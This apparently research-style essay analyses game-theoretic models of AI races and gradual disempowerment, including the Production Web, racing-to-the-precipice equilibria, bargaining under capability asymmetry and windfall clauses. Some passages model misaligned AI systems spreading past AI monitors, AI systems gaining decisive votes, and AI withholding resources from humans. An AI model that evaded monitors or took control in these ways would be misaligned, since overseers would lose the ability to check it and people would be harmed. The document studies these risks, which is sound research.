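Critch also argued that entities which only want more resources tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children, because they reinvest everything while the others spend part of what they have on the things they value. Christiano accepted the principle but thought the effect was far too slow to matter. In his example, people save 99% on average and one person saves 95%, and that person's share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

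The loss is smaller still if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. The wealth of the person who saves 95% then grows at 95/99, or about 0.96, of the average rate. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, that person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.96, or about 6,900, so the person keeps about 69% of the original share. The economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold to halve the share. Christiano's estimate comes closer if people save a fraction of their whole wealth each time the economy doubles. A 10,000-fold increase takes about 13.3 doublings, which would reduce the share to 58% of its original size.

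Critch replied that the important advantage is speed. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares mainly about efficient business develops within A. The subculture makes A more productive, and B imitates it to avoid falling behind. Each step is too small to alarm regulators, but the advantages add up.

The formula can represent this too. If consulting people reduces a company's growth rate by a tenth, its share falls to 40% of its original value during the same 10,000-fold expansion. If it halves the growth rate, the share falls to 1%. Critch's mechanism therefore needs a large slowdown and hardly works with one of a few percent. Neither man estimated the slowdown, though it is probably the most important number in their dispute.

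People can get richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Someone left with 1% of their original share of an economy that has grown 10,000-fold is 100 times richer. For the story to end in starvation, somebody has to take what people own or outbid them for what they need. Christiano thought that any harm from competition would come mainly through insecure property rights or war, and that the discussion should turn to the treaties that could prevent them.

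Christiano also asked why the efficient subculture would win. Critch pointed to a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups whose members all want the same thing cooperate better than groups with mixed aims. Production-minded parts of rival cultures might then work together and overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano replied that if an American and a Chinese industry made the same product, an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would earn less than one that sold them, so competition would weed out that kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained, and the exchange ended without resolving the question.

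### Could a few governments stop it?

Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, objected that the story leaves out the most powerful players, governments. In 2021 he put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that the race was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Shulman thought the governments were few enough to strike a bargain and rich enough to bear the cost of slowing down.

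The argument fits the example of the boards, where ten players fail and two succeed. Shulman acknowledged that the situation could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them. He also granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch estimated a chance of 10% or more that two or more cultures would race to the bottom and cause human extinction this century, and a chance of about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

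Another participant in the discussion described a war that starts without anyone knowingly taking a risk. Leaders see that their AI systems do well in many fields and wrongly conclude that they must also be good at military bargaining. The systems, which are loyal but not very competent, sincerely recommend threats that are carried out automatically, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that could not even forecast the danger. In this version, the war results mainly from a false belief. Competition may make leaders hurry, but they must also misjudge their systems' skill at bargaining, and a historian could look for evidence of that mistake.

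### Bargaining without leverage

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a different reason why institutions might stop serving people. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, but it loses that reason if machines can do their work.

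Mohseni (2026) developed a bargaining model of a very similar idea in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, and humans receive a share x. Their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of the resources humans hold. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, humans need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before.

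The other important quantity is the AI's independence, θ, the fraction of its output that it could produce without human help. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the AI doesn't care about people at all. Cooperation then adds only a tenth of its potential output, so it will give up at most a tenth of the resources in return. Humans need a fifth, so no agreement leaves them as well off as before. If θ were 0.7, the AI would be willing to give up as much as three tenths, and an agreement could leave humans at least as well off as before.

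Threats can make up for some of the lost dependence. In the first case, if humans could destroy output worth 15% of the AI's potential output, the AI would give up as much as 0.25 to avoid a conflict. But Mohseni measures this damage relative to what the AI can produce, so a fixed amount of damage is a smaller share of that output as the AI becomes more capable.

People may end up worse off even when the AI depends on them. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and for humans this may be less than they had before AI existed. Competition among humans makes this worse. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each receives no more than it would without an agreement. Mohseni's result gives "competitive pressure" a precise meaning by specifying who competes, for what, and how far the price falls.

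Once the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, only its concern for them can protect them. Mohseni represents this concern by α, the weight the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. With s at 5, α must be at least 0.76 if the AI can produce 10 units of its goal from all the resources, and at least 0.97 if it can produce 100. These numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The increase in the required α depends on the assumption that the AI can always find a use for more resources. If resources became more productive for humans just as quickly, the required α would level off below 1.

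Christiano's point that supporting people takes few resources is relevant here, but it isn't enough. Mohseni agrees that growth could make the share of resources needed to support humans very small, but replies that an AI with no concern for them has no reason to spend even that much. The two conclusions are compatible because Christiano assumed that the firms' AI systems still worked for human shareholders.

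Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, rather than deriving this from anyone's choices. Humanity is also a single player for most of the paper. In a two-period version, this player can halt the transition, and does so whenever it expects the later bargain to leave it worse off. In the race stories, humanity cannot act this way. Mohseni's model could therefore replace the last step of the Production Web, but we would need another game to explain how the firms reached that step.

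### The story, step by step

The Production Web has five main steps. The table shows how much of each step a game with fixed player preferences could explain.

| Step | What such a game could explain | What else the story needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption** | Firms automate because automated rivals would undercut them | Evidence that owners and customers will not tolerate slower firms |
| **Loss of checks** | Boards drop checks when each gains speed and most of the damage falls on others | An account of how people lose the ability to check, and why they notice too late |
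| **Drift of objectives** | Very little, since the objectives are part of the game's description | An account of how training and selection shape what AI systems pursue |
| **Failure of regulators** | Countries relax their rules to attract firms | A reason why a few strong states fail to agree, and an account of how the public reacts |
| **Loss of resources** | An independent AI without concern for people gives them nothing | An account of how AI came to be independent and unconcerned |

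Adoption is the easiest step to explain with a game-theoretic model. Loss of control is harder, because a board can lose control without deciding to give it up, even when no rival is close behind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely. They also get less practice at the task itself, so they get worse at spotting errors and taking over when something fails. Experienced programmers, for example, have come to treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

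A modeller can still describe the process mathematically. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) treats human capability as a quantity that shrinks as people delegate more, which leads them to delegate even more. The paper compares this to a bacterium living inside an insect, which has gone from about 4,300 genes to 580 because its host supplies what it needs. It also cites a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they stopped using it, they found 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

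In the model, capability recovers extremely slowly once it is close to zero, but doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of it. The feedback loop is explicit and the predictions are testable, as Elster would have wanted, but the model has no strategic players. Connecting it with Critch's story would require adding companies that choose how much practice to pay for while their rivals do the same.

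In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure the loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They study decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition, so there are ten coalitions of this minimum size. If AI systems hold two seats, all ten still include a person, but if they hold three, one coalition consists entirely of AI systems and the board can act without any human consent.

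People can also lose influence when fewer of them hold decision-making roles, or when AI selects the options they see. The second is difficult to notice because, as Boudreaux points out in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. He adds that each decision to delegate may make sense, while millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. In the model's most extreme state, a single smallest coalition settles every question. Moon and Boudreaux can therefore say how far an organization has moved towards that state, but their model doesn't explain why anyone delegates.

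Critch explains the drift of objectives less than any other step in his story. He says the firms' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which their makers tuned to produce good business results in the early days of the software boom. This is a claim about machine learning, and no analysis of the firms' incentives can establish it. Incentives could at most explain why the firms used the systems before understanding them.

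Selection among AI systems is another possible mechanism. Mohseni considers a population in which systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned systems leave none. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% aligned systems leave to people, so misaligned systems spread. If monitors catch 80% and take half, the expected penalty is 40%, and misaligned systems die out.

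The second result is less secure if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Detection then gets worse as misaligned systems become more common, and with these numbers the misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half of the population. The population drifts because some kinds of system become more common and others disappear, so no system has to change its aims. The penalties can include losing customers or having the developer withdraw the product, so competition between companies could slow this drift as well as cause it.

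Regulators fail partly because of a game between countries, as in the version where loose rules attract business. Shulman's objection applies to this step, and Jedlička raises a related one about the public. People respond to a new technology according to what they think it means, and their response can change what happens next. Jedlička's example is a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Game theorists can represent the bank as a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where everybody leaves their money in and one where everybody takes it out.

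The same may be true of political resistance to AI. People may find a campaign for regulation worth joining only if they expect others to join. A modeller can describe both the outcome in which people join and the one in which they don't, but would have to learn from politics and history why people came to expect one of them. Jedlička borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. In the Production Web everyone walks through, and although some people ask their governments to shut the firms down, they do so only after a shutdown would mean civil war. The story doesn't explain why so few of them asked earlier.

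## What does the racing-to-the-precipice model derive?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that are trying to build the first powerful AI and can speed up by neglecting safety. Critch listed this model as a RAAP. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2013 paper with first formalizing the race to the bottom on AI safety, and several later models build on it directly.

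The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

For example, a team with capability 1.5 that chooses a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 that chooses 0.5 and scores 0.7. The risk of disaster is then 50%, when it would have been 10% if the more capable team had won.

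A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Safety can change a score by at most 1, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is 10, even a team that drops every precaution will seldom overtake a more capable one. If μ is close to 0, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

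### The equilibrium when nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so each wins with probability 1/n if they all choose the same s.

If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average and losing to an equally careful rival gives it s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.

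The cut also has a cost. If the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team wins with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

In the model, the gain from a small cut in safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, contrary to what most race stories would suggest. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose recklessness causes the disaster.

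### What changes when teams learn their capabilities

In the second case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). The same comparison of gain and loss gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take larger risks because they need them to have any chance of winning.

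In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff is about s − Δ if it overtakes and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is better for the second team only if es is greater than Δ, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4.

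The table shows the average risk of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0 | 0.60 |
| **Their own capability** | 1/3 (0.33) | 0.67 |
| **Everyone's capability** | 5/12 (0.42) | 0.67 |

With two teams and no information, each team chooses safety s = 2/2 = 1 and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/2. The stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3. If everything is public, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap is also 2/3, but gaps above 1 add no safety, which lowers the winner's average safety to 7/12.

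### Does information always make the race more dangerous?

Information raises the risk in the table because some teams learn that cutting safety is worthwhile. A team that knows nothing weighs the same benefit and risk whether it is strong or weak. If it learns that it is weak, it has little chance of winning safely, so it loses little by cutting safety. When two teams learn that they are almost level, a small cut in safety can decide the race.

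When capabilities vary widely, the risk is much lower if teams know only their own capability than if all capabilities are public. In the first case, a reckless team wins only if it and all its rivals are weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to make the winner reckless. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1% if teams know only their own capabilities and about 10% if they know everyone's.

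Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless go too far in the paper's abstract, where they state that the danger increases with what teams know about each other. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 0 if teams know nobody's capabilities, 0.56 if they know only their own and 0.42 if they know everyone's, so telling teams about their rivals makes this race safer. They note the exception in the body of the paper and limit it to cases in which enmity and μ are both low.

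This is because public information lets a friendly rival concede. As enmity approaches zero, the leader can be fully safe with only a tiny lead. When capabilities are private, however, the formula still gives a risk of 1/3 for two teams and μ = 1, however small the enmity. A team at the bottom of the capability range almost never wins, so it risks almost nothing by cutting its safety, and even the slightest enmity gives it a reason to. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay ahead of it, which leads the teams above them to do the same.

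The claim that extra teams add danger also has an exception. When e = 0.5, μ = 4 and teams know only their own capabilities, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only if they could not find out each other's capabilities. Whether a more fragmented industry races harder also depends on how it divides its resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model in which fragmentation shifts resources towards speed.

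Recommending secrecy on the strength of these results would be rash, because in the model, teams choose their level of safety only once, for the whole race. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper that included Armstrong, objected that a lab may become much more careful if its leaders believe their own work is close to being dangerous. Learning about its own progress could then reduce the risk. In models where firms can keep adjusting their speed, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slowdown. When Armstrong and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2016, they added a caveat to the abstract that its lessons depend on whether the results persist in more realistic models.

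### How would the teams reach the equilibrium?

The model replaces "pressure" with three quantities: the number of teams (n), their enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ). It also predicts when competition will do no harm. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose full safety as long as μ is at least e times n.

Elster complained that economists often assume an equilibrium without showing how anyone gets there, and the complaint applies here. Armstrong and colleagues only suggest that each team reduces its safety "a little bit, then a little bit more" in response to the others. They mention that this process could be modeled but go straight to the equilibrium.

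Their suggestion works in a simple case with two teams that don't know their capabilities, where e = 1, μ = 1 and the equilibrium safety level is 0.5. Both teams begin at full safety and take turns choosing the best level given the other's current one. The first team cuts to 0.82, the second replies with 0.70, and the next choices are 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, so they approach the equilibrium within a few rounds.

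This version of the story requires assumptions that the original model doesn't make. The teams have to observe each other's safety levels and be able to change their own. They also have to be short-sighted, because 0.82 is the best choice only if the other team stays at 1. A team that foresaw the whole sequence might prefer not to start it.

The equilibrium with public capabilities is more fragile. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader keeps its safety level at 0.4 because its rival is at 0.2, just short of overtaking. But the rival has no incentive to stay at exactly 0.2, since it loses anyway and would do equally well if it lost at a higher level of safety. If it chose more safety, the leader could do the same, and overtaking would become profitable again.

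The score c − s also builds in a fixed tradeoff between safety and speed, because each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit, for every team and at every level. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) makes the tradeoff adjustable, with a parameter θ that sets how much the cost of safety rises with performance. If θ is 0.5, a 10% increase in performance lowers safety by about 5% unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, higher performance doesn't directly reduce safety, though money spent on one still can't be spent on the other. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also notes that customers are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that isn't both capable and safe, so some developers may need safety to compete.

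Hardly anything in the equations is specific to AI, as another commenter in *AI arms race* noticed. The equations would apply equally well to a race to engineer organisms or build a superweapon, provided that the first team to succeed wins the prize and a failure ruins everyone. The model can explain why teams in such a race would cut safety, but it cannot establish whether AI development is such a race.

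### What difference does luck make?

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states compete, and a number m, called decisiveness, determines how reliably the higher score wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 73% chance of winning if m is 10, but only a 55% chance if m is 2. As m grows without limit, their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

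Luck matters most in close races. Comparing the gain and cost of a small cut in safety gives a level of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1, for two equally capable states that know they are equal. With an enmity (e) of 0.9, they choose 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. When m is 2, they choose full safety because cutting corners no longer gives them enough of an advantage. Luck also gives a state that is behind some chance of winning, so it is no longer indifferent to its own safety.

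Public information is dangerous mainly because it reveals when a race is close, so it is less dangerous when luck helps decide the winner. In an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information when m was above 6 and safer when m was below 6. The earlier result that states are at least as safe knowing no one's capabilities, including their own, as knowing only their own still held.

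Cold War history illustrates the argument. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States hurried to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Under the model, the United States might have given up the race if the Soviet Union had publicly demonstrated a large lead. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 shows the opposite danger, because it publicly revealed that the race was close and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme.

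These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and did not test it on a larger set. The missile figures also measure how much a country built, not how many precautions it abandoned.

Another of their extensions lets the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a lab that comes second may also run dangerous tests. When both sides' precautions matter, each side receives less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less of it. This makes the race more dangerous, whatever the two sides know.

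### What if states can only race or pause?

A government may not be able to choose a safety level as precise as 0.63. Roussel and colleagues instead give two states a choice between pausing (s = 1) and racing (s = 0.85). They also allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of the prize. Two of the four outcomes they find, both states pausing and both racing, correspond to the original model. The third is a stag hunt, in which each state will pause if it expects the other to. In the fourth, the leading state pauses and the one behind it races.

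They present the greater harm from a disaster as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that model can already represent it. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −C. Only the relative distances between these values affect a player's choice, so we can add C to each and divide by 1 + C. Winning is then worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and losing is worth C/(1 + C), so the enmity e is 1/(1 + C). If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, C is 1 and the enmity is 0.5.

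The difference comes from restricting states to two options. For equally capable states in their model, with the amount of luck that corresponds to m = 5, the formulas imply that a mutual pause is an equilibrium if e is below about 0.57, and that a mutual race is one if e is above about 0.32. Between these values, both are possible. If the same states could choose any level of safety, they would settle on a single level, about 0.89 when e is 0.45. AI racing can therefore have one equilibrium or two depending on how finely governments can adjust their policies. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, such as continuing development with more attention to safety, would be best in some circumstances.

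The conclusions can also change when states can choose to wait. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states can use a dangerous technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. In the original model with public capabilities, by contrast, a smaller gap makes the leader less safe or leaves its safety unchanged. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that making a technology safer can encourage states to use versions they would otherwise avoid, which offsets some or all of the benefit.

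### Can developers agree to share the prize?

Since enmity drives the race, one remedy is to make losing less harmful. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the version of the racing model in which capabilities are public during the race.

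The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may not like the causes that receive the money, so Bova and colleagues introduce donation enmity, d. It works like e, and d = 0.2 means that firms consider giving the whole prize to these causes 20% as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the enmity that matters for the race from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose two firms have enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 2. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23%. If they pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk to 13%. If they pledge the whole prize, neither firm cares who wins, and both choose full safety.

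Firms can gain from the clause even though they give money away. Without it, each firm in the example expects a payoff of 0.58. With a full pledge it gets 1 − d, so signing is worthwhile if d is below about 0.42. The case for signing is stronger in more dangerous races. For five firms with e = 1 and μ = 2, the expected payoff without a clause is only 0.07, so they would sign unless they thought the donations were almost as bad as a disaster.

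A firm might still hope to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Bova and colleagues avoid this by making the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. They also consider firms that negotiate after learning who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5 and d is 0.2, a pledge of 56% is enough to bring it to full safety, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

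Bova and colleagues conclude that the promise is credible because firms that learn their position during the race seldom want to abandon the clause. But the temptation to abandon it is greatest after the race. A firm that has won safely gets 1 if it keeps the whole prize and only 1 − τd if it honours the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but in their equations they assume that it honours the pledge.

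The AI researcher Jan Leike made this objection to the original proposal in 2020. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines a company with annual profits of $11 trillion, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* adds that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise.

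Some companies have begun to make related promises. While preparing to list its shares, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of them to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved, bringing the total for the public good to roughly 20% (Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*). If both firms in the example gave away 20% of the prize and d were 0.2, the risk would fall from 23% to 19%. A pledge by only one company would reduce the risk less, because that company would still mind losing to a rival as much as before. Anthropic has said little about who would receive the money, which a rival would need to know to decide how much it minded losing.

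## When is a race between labs a prisoner's dilemma?

People who doubt that AI developers will ever hold back often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Some use the term for any rivalry that leaves everyone worse off. Strictly, it applies only if each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Even a fierce race may not meet these conditions.

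### One race, four games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a simple race designed for an experiment with volunteers. Two companies develop a technology over an average of nine rounds, and in each round each chooses to work safely or unsafely. Safe work moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie. Each company also earns a small income every round, which is higher for unsafe work.

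Suppose each company has to choose one way of working for the whole race. If both work safely, each gets half the prize and earns 1 per round, for a total of 50 + 9 = 59. If both work unsafely, each still gets half the prize but earns 2 per round, for a total of 68. If only one works unsafely, it wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 per round, for a total of 121.6, while its safe rival earns 0.6 per round, for a total of 5.4.

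A company that always works unsafely and wins or ties also has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Its expected payoff is 68(1 − p) against an unsafe rival and 121.6(1 − p) against a safe one. The safe company's payoffs of 59 and 5.4 don't change, because it runs no such risk and its rival's setback doesn't affect it.

| Chance of ruin (p) | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Game |
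|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 61.2 | 109.4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| **0.3** | 47.6 | 85.1 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **0.7** | 20.4 | 36.5 | Safe | Unsafe | Stag hunt |
| **0.95** | 3.4 | 6.1 | Safe | Safe | Harmony |

When p is below about 0.13, both companies work unsafely and prefer this to both working safely. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The companies face no dilemma and would not want an agreement to work safely, although the public might want them to have one.

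Between 0.13 and 0.515, each company still does better by working unsafely, but both would rather they both worked safely, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.515, the payoff from exploiting a safe rival falls to 59. Above 0.515, a company will work safely if its rival does, so the game is a stag hunt. Above 0.921, the payoff from unsafe work is below 5.4 even against an unsafe rival, so working safely is best whatever the other company does.

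Every row of the table has the same rivals, prize and advantage of speed, so "competitive pressure" would describe all four games equally well.

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the strategies available to companies as well as the payoffs. In a nine-round race with p at 0.9, a company that works unsafely in just one round has a 10% risk of a setback, because the risk depends on the share of unsafe rounds. Against a rival that is always safe, it wins by half a step, and its expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han found that when companies could use strategies like this, unconditional safety was not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they tested.

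### How much trust does a stag hunt need?

The boundary at 0.515 is less sharp than it looks, because in a stag hunt a company's choice also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to work safely. Askell and colleagues stated the general rule in 2019 that a company should cooperate if, given the probability it assigns to its rival's cooperation, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting.

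With p at 0.7, a company gains 22.5 by working safely if its rival is also safe (59 instead of 36.5) and loses 15 if the rival is unsafe (5.4 instead of 20.4). Working safely is therefore the better choice if the company thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to be safe. That threshold rises to 68% with p at 0.6 and 98% with p at 0.52, so a race that has only just become a stag hunt is almost as hard to make safe as a prisoner's dilemma.

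Askell and colleagues also changed Elster's definition of a collective action problem, which he had taken from the economist Thomas Schelling. Elster used the term only where people gain by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues made the gain depend on what people expect others to do. Their definition therefore includes a stag hunt between companies that distrust each other, which Elster's excludes.

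Askell and colleagues argued that people can solve such a problem by changing the payoffs, the level of trust, or both. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products costly. In the example with p at 0.3, a fine of 27 for unsafe work would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine of 43 would make safe work the best choice whatever the rival did.

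Industries have also tried to change their own payoffs, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compared the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

### What do states gain by going first?

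A setback in the example ruins only the company that has it, but many people who worry about advanced AI expect a disaster to hit everyone. If the winner's ruin also wiped out its rival, the safe company's payoff of 5.4 would shrink to 5.4(1 − p). That is less than 68(1 − p) for any p below 1, so unsafe work would be the best reply to an unsafe rival. Harmony would disappear, and the stag hunt would extend from 0.515 up to 1.

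*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a shared danger of this kind in a race between two countries. Both are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the work that now requires human thinking. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

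Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below 0.5. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

For example, let A be 100, B 20 and x 0.2. If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an expected payoff of 60. Accelerating alone adds 0.3 × 80 = 24, before subtracting c. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 74, so it accelerates. If c is 40, it expects only 44, so it prefers to keep to the baseline as long as its rival does. The model contains two games, and the report's title names only one of them.

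Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, however large c is. If a rival accelerates, the danger is already at its maximum, so a country that joins in improves its chances without adding to the danger. Abraham and colleagues mention that this assumption could be wrong. Suppose one accelerating country causes a harm of 10 and two cause a harm of 40. Each country would then accelerate if the other held back, and hold back if the other accelerated. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

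Income from less advanced AI could lead countries to accelerate even when fear of catastrophe would otherwise restrain them. In another version of the model, countries choose a pace and keep to it, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, they earn returns from less advanced AI. If the chance is 10%, nine rounds pass on average before AGI arrives. With c at 40, the danger outweighs the gain from accelerating alone by 16. But if acceleration also earned an extra 2 in each of those nine rounds, the additional 18 would make it worthwhile for a country to accelerate even if its rival kept to the baseline.

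### How bad does a disaster have to be?

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. If neither side builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, that side gains 1 and the other loses 1. But with probability q, the winner loses control and both sides lose D.

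If q is the risk of disaster and D is how bad a disaster is relative to the value of winning, a side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − q) − qD. This exceeds the 0 it gets from a mutual pause only if q is below 1/(1 + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk. At a 5% risk, building alone is worth 0.5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while at a 20% risk it is worth −1 and the game is a stag hunt.

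Hunter Ash, who opposes a pause and is quoted in the essay, claims that restraint makes sense only if the risk of doom is well above 50%. In this model, the threshold is 50% if a disaster is only as bad as winning is good. According to the essay, most decision-makers would probably consider a disaster much worse than that, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

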